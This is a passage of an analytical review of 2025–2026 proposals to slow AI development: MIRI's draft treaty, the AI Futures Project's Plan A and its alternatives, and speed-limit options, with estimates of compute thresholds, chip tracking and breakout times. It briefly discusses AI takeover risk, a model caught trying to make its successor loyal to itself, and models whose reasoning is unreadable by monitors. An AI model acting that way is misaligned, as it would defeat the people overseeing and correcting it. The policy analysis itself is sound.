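|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 0.016 | 14 months |
| 16 times | 1 | 0.004 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 0.27 | 0.00007 | 8 months |

The highest figure is probably too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. But at any of these rates, the limit would not stay effective for long. It would also lose some of its effect before the agreement began, which MIRI expected to happen one to two years after publication. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would produce a model as good as one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. At the highest rate, it would match one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators would have to choose new limits before they signed,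 and those would keep becoming outdated unless governments could also slow the research.

### The research ban

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think the agreement would fail without them. They worry about sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different kind of AI might need few specialised chips, and monitoring data centers would then not help much.

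Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data center easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

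Few people have the skills to do the forbidden work, which makes enforcement more plausible. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each government would also have to punish violations. In notes to the draft, the authors suggest considering whether deliberate attempts to build superintelligence should count as crimes against humanity.

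This kind of control has precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. In the 1990s, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. But nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large factories. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI, and the authors admit that intelligence agencies could miss them.

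Article VIII covers improvements that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed, but much progress comes from small improvements. Twelve monthly gains of 10% multiply to a factor of about three, so a ban that caught only dramatic advances could allow the trend it is meant to stop. The book's treaty avoids this by restricting any work that improves the methods behind the most advanced models, along with all research on AI beyond machine learning. This broader restriction is much harder to evade, but it could cover a large part of computer science.

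The list of approved techniques, which the book's treaty lacks, closes some of the gap. A researcher might legally discover a slightly better method, but no developer could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had added it to the list, though smaller runs would not need this approval.

Epoch AI raises another difficulty. Most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. The draft defines selecting and generating data as development methods, so the ban could cover them. But people improve data in many ordinary ways, such as correcting errors in a medical archive, and officials would struggle to decide which of these were AI research.

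Critics who favor slower, supervised development object that the ban would also hold back alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Researchers learn much from experiments on capable models and can use the models to help with the work. Article IV does allow exemptions for safety evaluations, and a research group could ask the technical body for more computing power. The authors doubt that AI can safely do alignment research for people, because a model too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may be untrustworthy. People who expect moderately capable AI to be both useful and controllable will think that much of the time gained by the ban would be wasted.

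### Two governments with a veto

The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. The book's treaty spreads power much more widely:

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China, with others added later | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
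| Most decisions | Consensus | Majority |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing | Approved if the agency does not respond in 30 days |
| Details of declared runs | The United States and China receive everything | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation |
| Annual chip production | Council may set a limit | Monitored, with no limit |
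| Amendments | Consensus of the council | Any member state can block them |

The revised version suits the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, because neither is likely to let a majority of other countries decide how it uses its own data centers. But the veto weakens inspections. If Chinese intelligence found signs of an undeclared data center in Nevada, China could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The United States would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours if the council agreed, but as a council member it could veto the request. Under the book's treaty, it would have only one of 15 votes. In both versions, it could reject individual inspectors.

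Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence to make up for this. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort, receive all the information the technical body collected, and promise not to hide anything from the other's satellites. China would probably treat a refused inspection as evidence of cheating, but it would still not know what was in the building.

The veto also affects how quickly the limits can change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so either government could end a stricter limit by withholding approval.

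A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows any member to use cyberattacks or military force against facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that have not joined. The attacker has to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has gone. It cannot use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

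These conditions address some of the criticism Yudkowsky received in 2023 for proposing airstrikes on data centers. They don't remove the danger of war, because a target outside the agreement isn't bound by it. They also bind the two most powerful members only loosely. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so it couldn't condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed.

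### No ceiling on the total

The agreement caps chips outside declared sites at 16 H100-equivalents per group but sets no fixed limit inside them. A state could hold ten million H100-equivalents and use all of them for inference, provided that inspectors could confirm that nobody was doing forbidden work. Only Article VI provides for a wider cap, by letting the Executive Council limit annual production to replacements for old chips and modest growth. Since both governments would have to agree on the number, production would start without a limit.

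Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and closing the factories. A state that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They decided against this because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips well enough to make destroying them unnecessary. Letting members keep their chips also gives other countries a reason to join.

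The drawback is a very short breakout time. A state with one million H100-equivalents in a monitored site could expel the inspectors and, at 40% utilisation, pass 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^26 in three days. It would finish the larger run within the five days it has to answer a complaint, so other governments would have to act before holding a hearing.

Gathering the chips makes that kind of response easier, because rivals know where to strike. In this respect the agreement depends on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, though with clearer red lines. A state that withdraws lawfully must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its covered chips and its chipmaking equipment. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, by contrast, a departing state could spend its notice period buying chips. But a government that has decided to build superintelligence may not cooperate.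 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions. The draft's notes mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving the most important data centers to third countries.

### Limits below the level of existing models

The ban would have outlawed the training of models that people were already using safely. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

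MIRI agrees that the models of 2025 did not pose the kind of danger the agreement is meant to prevent. It still chose a limit below existing levels because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and because developers can test a model's abilities only after training it. MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake. The Washington Naval Treaty set a precedent for limits below existing levels by making its members scrap dozens of large warships.

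MIRI acknowledges that its choice of numbers is still a gamble. MIRI is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough with whatever improvements people make illegally afterwards.

One reader of the proposal thought the 16-chip limit far too strict. The largest training runs then took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need

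5 × 10^26 / (8 × 10^15) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds,

or 1,981 years, to do the same. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need roughly 50 years even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. One of the authors replied that the two sides were mainly measuring against different targets, 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 10^24, and that 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time.

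The reader's arithmetic is right, but it allows for very little progress in algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a tenfold improvement would take about two years. In less than six years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 500, which would cut the 1,981 years to about four. A limit of 64 chips would therefore be reasonable if the research ban worked, but much too high otherwise.

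### Authoritarian misuse

An agreement that registers chips, approves training runs and monitors researchers gives governments powers they could abuse. *Alignment to evil* warns that authoritarians could also take over the project that eventually built superintelligence, because governments would probably organise any shutdown and decide how it ended.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence first and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. They would reduce the risk of abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the rules transparent. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear sites, restricts exports and conducts extensive surveillance.

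This argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is close would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. The revised draft is somewhat milder than the book's treaty, which would have the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. But the draft also gives China's one-party government a permanent veto, which makes shared control a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

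### Political will and the staged start

The authors accept that no government is ready to sign, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often appears suddenly, and that a crisis, a popular movement or a better understanding of the danger among politicians could produce it. Membership benefits would help recruit smaller countries, which would otherwise lose access to chips, but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which would give up the most and could expect to get chips anyway.

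An appendix to the agreement therefore describes a gradual route:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them.
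4. The full agreement takes effect.

Later stages would use the halt to solve alignment and other problems, and eventually to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues call the route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The book's treaty advises against smaller first steps that let AI development continue, because its authors think the situation is already out of control.

Most arms control has developed in stages, and the early stages of this agreement would be useful even if the later ones never followed. But delay is a particular problem here, because the number of chips that can safely go unmonitored would keep falling while governments negotiated.

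### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. They thought the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence through inference alone, so they could focus on limiting training and leave inference mostly unrestricted.

MIRI recommended keeping new models below the frontier of November 2025. Developers have passed that frontier many times since. The agreement would come too late to prevent the training of the models they have released, and it would let everyone keep using them. Rendall and colleagues think AI has arguably begun to improve itself.

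If models in monitored sites can do much of the work of AI researchers, those sites could produce the better algorithms that Article VIII forbids without any training runs. Interviews with researchers would not reveal this work, and slow connections between chips would not prevent it, because they hinder training but not inference. Inspectors would need to know what the models were working on. The draft anticipates this problem and warns that checks on inference would be more invasive and might be impossible. It also has no rule for which existing models data centers may run, or for whom, so a government that adopted the agreement now would probably have to decide.

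## July 2026: more chips, nearly all of them supervised

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would halt large training runs, perhaps for decades. Eight months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) proposed a much shorter halt. After that halt, the United States and China would let developers train more capable models in supervised data centers, and the number of AI chips could grow enormously. The aim is to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe.

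Plan A is a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. It assumes that the American government decides wisely and that other governments follow their own interests. The authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and they don't expect it to happen. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements, five of the six authors estimated the chance that it would, and their estimates ranged from 3 to 15%. All five thought an almost unrestrained race was the most likely outcome.

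### From 2029 to 2040

The agreement begins a year before AI would otherwise have taken over all AI research.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes the agreement and China accepts. Companies declare their chips and stop all new training runs, but keep running existing models. |
| 2030 | Training resumes under common safety rules, and developers have to publish their methods. |
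| 2030 to 2035 | Both countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on what AI may be able to do. |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising. |
| 2035 to 2040 | Researchers use these AIs, inside guarded data centers, to work on alignment. |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AIs they have learned to trust, and careful work on superintelligence begins. |

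The chip count starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, about $100 million worth. Within a year it covers every company that holds more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 280 million. Analysts from many countries study the declared purchases and sales, and inspectors visit the sites. All declared chips and all new ones go to data centers that the other side may audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls these "whitesites". Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also wrote some passages of the scenario but is not one of its six authors.

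Alexander expects the monitoring devices for these sites to take one or two years to develop, whereas Harack and colleagues allowed five years for verifying rules on what data centers compute. The pause in training is meant to cover the time before the devices are ready, because it is easier for inspectors to check that a data center is doing no training than to check which kind it is doing.

Timing may be a bigger problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Hamamoto reports Kokotajlo's personal guess that there is about a 50% chance AI will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo is right, an agreement that begins in 2029 has about an even chance of coming too late to slow that automation.

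### Why the stock of chips may grow

Plan A limits chip production, but loosely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and an American ceiling of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The ceiling is about 18 times the world's stock at the start of the agreement. By 2034 in the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents.

The tighter limits apply to algorithms. Developers have to convince regulators that a new model is safe, and regulators can forbid training methods they consider dangerous. Developers must also publish their methods, so rival companies and outside researchers can warn of dangers too. Publication also gives companies less commercial reason to look for better methods, since competitors could copy them at once. But in the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader quotes an author as conceding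 that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains the preference for hardware. A secret project can copy a better algorithm but can't copy a data center, which inspectors can watch and governments can destroy. Extra chips also let developers accept a "safety tax", the additional computation that a safer method needs. For example, many models now reason in readable text, which lets people and other AIs monitor them. A model that reasoned in strings of internal numbers might be more efficient, but nobody could follow its reasoning. Governments could ban such models and let developers use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

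Publishing algorithms helps secret projects as well as safety researchers. The essay estimates the trade-off on the assumption that half of AI progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms and data:

| Policy | Share of progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
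| Isolate the auditors and publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate the auditors and let them send only a yes or no | 7% | 0% |

Plan A chooses the first policy, so a secret project would get more than a third of all progress without doing the work itself. The author accepts this because the project would have few chips to use it on. These percentages are one person's guesses, but they show how heavily the plan relies on the chip count.

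### The chips that nobody finds

Alexander writes that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The supplement on covert projects gives a median of about 0.5% for a competent Chinese effort, with an 80% range of 0.1 to 1.4%. The 1.5% left untracked in Alexander's figure is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

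The scenario's investigators cannot trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners scrapped old chips. Satellite images reveal data centers that hold half of the missing chips. To find the rest, governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Koopmanschap and Barten were less hopeful about today's stock. They expected around a million of 20 million chips, or 5%, to stay untraced. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a million H100s would be only 0.4% of the 280 million in the scenario. But the hidden share would fall that far only if governments had nearly perfect records of the chips that factories make from now on.

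A small share can still be a lot of computing. For every 10 million H100-equivalents in the world, 1.5% is 150,000, and in 100 days at 40% utilisation they could perform

150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about the size of the largest training runs when Scher and colleagues published their draft. The scenario's stock is 28 times larger:

| Hidden share | Chips hidden out of 10 million | FLOP in 100 days | Chips hidden out of 280 million | FLOP in 100 days |
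|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.4 million | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 million | 9.7 × 10^27 |
| 1.5% | 150,000 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 million | 1.5 × 10^28 |

If the owners could connect the hidden chips for one run, even the smallest share of the scenario's stock would pass Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within about three weeks. Chip tracking of this quality could not enforce any of the compute thresholds in earlier proposals. Plan A relies instead on secret projects being too slow to matter.

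The authors' own estimate of how speed depends on chips gives a rough check. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports it, ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. Suppose a leading company with a fifth of the world's chips would need a year. A secret project with 1.5% has about 13 times fewer chips, so it would need

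5^(log10 13.3) ≈ 6 years.

With 0.5% of the world's chips, a secret project would need about 13 years. Alexander reports that the time in the authors' fuller model is "somewhere north of a decade". The rough check suggests that the time depends a good deal on the share of chips hidden from governments. If they missed 1.5% of chips instead of 0.5%, a secret project might finish well before 2040.

A secret project would also have to avoid detection. The AI Futures Project gives the one in its scenario less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A co-author of *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a 20% chance of a broader danger, that a secret project overtakes the legal ones or comes close enough to make them rush.

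Growth in the legal stock makes the inspectors' work harder. To rule out the diversion of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, they would have to account for 99.5% of the world's computing in 2029, and 99.998% in 2034, when the stock would reach 60 billion. The essay acknowledges this problem, which is one reason it proposes letting the stock grow only as fast as verification improves.

### If the agreement collapses

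The authors think an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If it does, the extra chips would be available for a race. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares them to dry tinder that people stack inside a city while trying to control a fire.

By his reading of the plan, the world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would go 5^2 = 25 times faster in 2033 and 5^4 = 625 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

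The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the rival government. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its chips abroad rather than let the other seize them. Both would then rely on smaller reserves at home, in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement.

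Davidson doubts that this would work in time. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its new models to a safe place. The other government might also decide not to act, because the fear of retaliation that discourages attacks in a nuclear standoff would here discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race.

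Governments would have to destroy more than chips. AI-run factories and robots could quickly replace lost chips, so the plan puts the factories and robots in exposed zones as well. By the mid-2030s, destroying everything in these zones could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests giving very reliable AI systems the power to bomb data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could then do immense damage.

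*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main danger. It argues that a fast intelligence explosion could be safer than a slow one today if researchers have learned to align AI by the time the agreement fails. This is a reasonable answer if the agreement collapses in 2039, but a much weaker one if it collapses in 2032, when the number of chips would have multiplied but most of the alignment research would remain to be done. *Five counterintuitive insights* accepts that the chip build-up could leave the world worse off than no slowdown if governments have not prepared to get rid of the chips.

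### Plan A*: fewer chips, better algorithms

Davidson leans toward the opposite approach of adding no more hardware and letting software advance slowly. The discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement includes a similar idea called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the chip supply but let algorithm research continue, expecting the shortage to slow it. A supporter thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. One of the scenario's authors counts it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

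Whether Plan A* buys more time depends on how much the shortage slows research. In Plan A, hardware alone multiplies the world's computing by about 10,000 between 2030 and 2040. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms would take this long to have the same effect:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 years |
| 2 times | 13 years |
| 1.5 times | 23 years |

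If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, freezing the stock of chips would add no time. To add 15 to 30 years by this measure, the chip shortage would have to slow that improvement to between 1.4 and 1.8 times a year. That is plausible, because researchers need chips to test new methods. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The comparison is crude, since it leaves out Plan A's own progress in algorithms and its deliberate pause in 2035.

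Plan A* also requires less of regulators. In a hypothetical example from a critic of Plan A, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the dataset has made the company's model smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The American safety institute has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The critic doubted that governments could slow progress more than twofold in this way and trusted them much more to control chip factories. Under MIRI's draft, regulators would face the same difficulty in deciding which small improvements to forbid.

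Davidson adds that governments can correct a shortage of chips more easily than a surplus. They can limit hardware first and build more if they later find that they can verify its use and destroy it quickly. But if they build first and find that they can't, they would have to destroy data centers that people depend on.

This is a good reason to begin with a chip cap. The disadvantages are that secret projects can steal better algorithms and that developers would have fewer chips for the extra work that safety requires. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer.

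### Plan S: a long shutdown

The scenario includes a short alternative called Plan S, which resembles MIRI's draft treaty. Under Plan S, governments track most chips, stop large training runs and ban research on better algorithms. People keep using existing models, and their use roughly doubles because chips are no longer needed for training. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

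The authors say that Plan S might be better than Plan A and would be simpler to carry out. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about aligning advanced AI because they would have had none to study. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts the tenfold slowdown and expects it to require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance.

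Another participant wanted to make a collapse less dangerous by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines used in those factories, so that countries that wanted to race again would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One author replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more, because nobody else would have many. The participant answered that AI chips probably wear out after about five years, and that countries serious enough to destroy their own factories would bomb a secret project once they found it.

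The three plans differ most in what they need to work and in what they leave behind:

| | Plan A | Plan A* | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stock grows, nearly all supervised | Supply restricted | Tracked, with no large training runs |
| Algorithms | Regulators slow them | They advance, but a shortage of chips slows them | Research banned |
| Buys most time if | The agreement lasts and regulators can judge new methods | Regulators can't control research, but research needs many chips | Governments keep up the ban for decades |
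| After a collapse | Very fast race, unless governments destroy the chips | Race with a limited stock | Race with the existing stock, unless governments have dismantled it |

*Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% for ten years of well-executed Plan A, 50% for ten years of crude limits on computing, and 20% for no slowdown. The first two figures compare Plan A at its best with a crude version of the alternative. Eli Lifland, another author, puts Plan A's chance at only 42% when he allows for less competent versions. Much of its advantage therefore depends on governments carrying it out well.

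### An algorithm that needs few chips

All three plans would be much less effective if someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One reader of the announcement expected researchers to find and publish such a method, and wanted laws against spreading advanced AI knowledge, like those for radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A would instead require developers to publish nearly everything.

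Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve, since if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and either could use it in secret. The reader replied that any delay was worth having, even if it didn't prevent the disaster. One author was open to stricter controls on research but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

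A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies more directly that sudden advances that need little computing power have been rare. The commenter would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into finding them. It might, because the scenario has huge numbers of AIs that can match the best human researchers by 2035. The plan tries to limit this by making publicly released AIs bad at AI research, but regulators would have to keep that restriction working for years.

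Alexander accepts that such agreements become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware. He expects Plan A can slow progress toward that point but not stop it, which he gives as a reason to finish the work within a few decades.

### Whether the two governments would sign

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that countries facing the same danger can still disagree about who gains from an agreement. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which he says makes it attractive in Beijing and hard to accept in Washington. If the agreement instead preserved the American lead, China would see it as containment, and better inspections can't resolve that disagreement.

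Davidson has a related worry that a collapse of the agreement would leave China in a stronger position than it is now, even if both sides destroyed their exposed chips. China would have the best published algorithms and a larger industrial base than the United States.

Friedman also thinks the scenario gives each government the other's strengths. The United States reorganises private industry as quickly as China might, and China opens its laboratories to auditors as the United States might. He points out that the scenario moves from immature prototypes to near-complete supervision of the world's chips in about three years, although its authors consider important parts of the technology behind schedule or not yet begun. Canada and Mongolia would have interests of their own. Valuable data centers within easy reach of a rival could also tempt that rival to strike first in a crisis.

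He would start with advance notice of important projects, limited inspections of civilian data centers, crisis hotlines and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. This is close to the gradual route in MIRI's appendix. It looks more achievable, but it would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion if one is only a few years away.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two leaders argue on the telephone until China gives in. If bargaining fails, the only threat left is to destroy both countries' data centers, and the essay compares this arrangement to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

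The critic also doubts that China would think it needed the agreement. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and its leaders may not believe that a short lead in AI could decide everything.

One author replied that even transparency and a mutual threat would be better than today's race, and invited others to propose a better structure. He added that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. The critic answered that a government could use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, it might gain if both countries lost theirs.

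The reply is a good defence of sharing information, but not of exposing data centers before agreeing on how to settle disputes. MIRI's draft at least gives an accused state deadlines for explaining itself and a list of milder penalties. Plan A could borrow these without changing its approach to chips.

### Tracking chips and watching people

Many readers objected that Plan A would create a surveillance state. Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Sites that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs.

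He compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit them, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find the rules annoying, but the rules have not created a "global panopticon". He guesses that Plan A would make AI chips one of the most heavily regulated American industries, up from about average now. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security, with little public protest.

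Ordinary computers would be exempt. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000. Alexander cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, governments might tax them or require chips that can't train AI. He concedes one real loss of freedom, since companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

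This convincingly answers the objection to registering chips. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem, that the monitoring devices could let governments read what people ask AI and what it answers. Under the plan, providers would have to delete some of this material immediately, but that guarantee covers little of the world's computing. According to the essay, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents would have the full guarantee, or about one in a million. At most 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none.

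These limits are in some tension with the plan's own principles. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, says data centers serving customers would remain private. By the 2030s, people in the scenario would use AI for most of their work and many of their decisions, so access to their conversations would give a government enormous power.

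One author answered that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments won an AI race, and that Plan A would spread the technology among more companies and countries. He thought the plan would still work if it allowed open-weight models and protected a much larger share of conversations. Another participant replied that governments able to carry out Plan A could leave out the privacy rules and would have reason to. Nothing in the plan would prevent this. China would want to verify that the United States was not training forbidden models, but would have little reason to check whether Americans could talk to an AI in private.

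## Summer and autumn 2026: proposals to limit the speed of AI progress

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who similarly thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

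Unlike a fixed ceiling on compute, a speed limit doesn't require negotiators to guess where the danger begins, provided that researchers learn to control each model before the next one arrives. To set their ceilings, Scher and colleagues had to guess that 10^24 FLOP was too little for superintelligence, and Aguirre had to choose 10^27. But under a speed limit, developers would still build dangerous models eventually, so the benefit depends on how people use the extra time.

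### Four ways to slow an AI company

The AI Futures Project, which had just published Plan A, responded to the letter within about a week with four tentative options for American law. It would start with the simplest and move toward the harder ones, using either the second or third but not both.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on making the best models more capable. A company could use its chips only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. It could still prepare by generating training data before the pause began, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

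The second option divides a company's computing by purpose. At least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research because most projects mix the two, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from work done with the 25%. If it used that computing to improve its models, its competitors would share the benefit without sharing the cost.

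A company won't run safety experiments on its best secret methods if publication would reveal them. The proposal would start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions for sensitive code, and raise the share once the rules seemed to work. It would also forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a friendly customer could use the 70% to produce training data and sell it back.

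The third option is an age rule. Companies could use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The rule would barely slow research when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as the newest one, but it would slow research a lot when progress is fast and the old model is far behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. It would also give the public a model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, and would delay the point at which a misaligned model could tamper with its successor.

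The fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming month would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month. The authors derive that figure from an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, and good regulation could lower it to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months would give a total risk of

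1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42.

The paper calls this limit "enormously high". American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Under a fixed monthly limit, slower development also raises the total risk allowed, because the risk accumulates each month. If the same development took 30 months, three companies at 1% would reach a total of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, regulators would have to lower the monthly limit to about 0.6%.

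Unlike the other options, a risk ceiling would nevertheless push a company to withdraw a model it caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A rule about shares of computing would let the company keep using that model, only more slowly. Under a risk ceiling, a company may also go faster if it can show its methods are safe, whereas regulators would have to decide when to change the shares. The authors suggest that regulators follow scores on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

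This approach is open to corruption because risk estimates are judgments. Companies would press assessors to be lenient, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Corruption is easier to catch under a 70% rule, because an auditor can check whether the company complied.

### Shares of a growing total

The AI Futures Project's main proposals only divide up the use of chips that companies already have or may buy later. None of the four options caps the number of chips, although the project lists the supply of computing power among the things a government could restrict.

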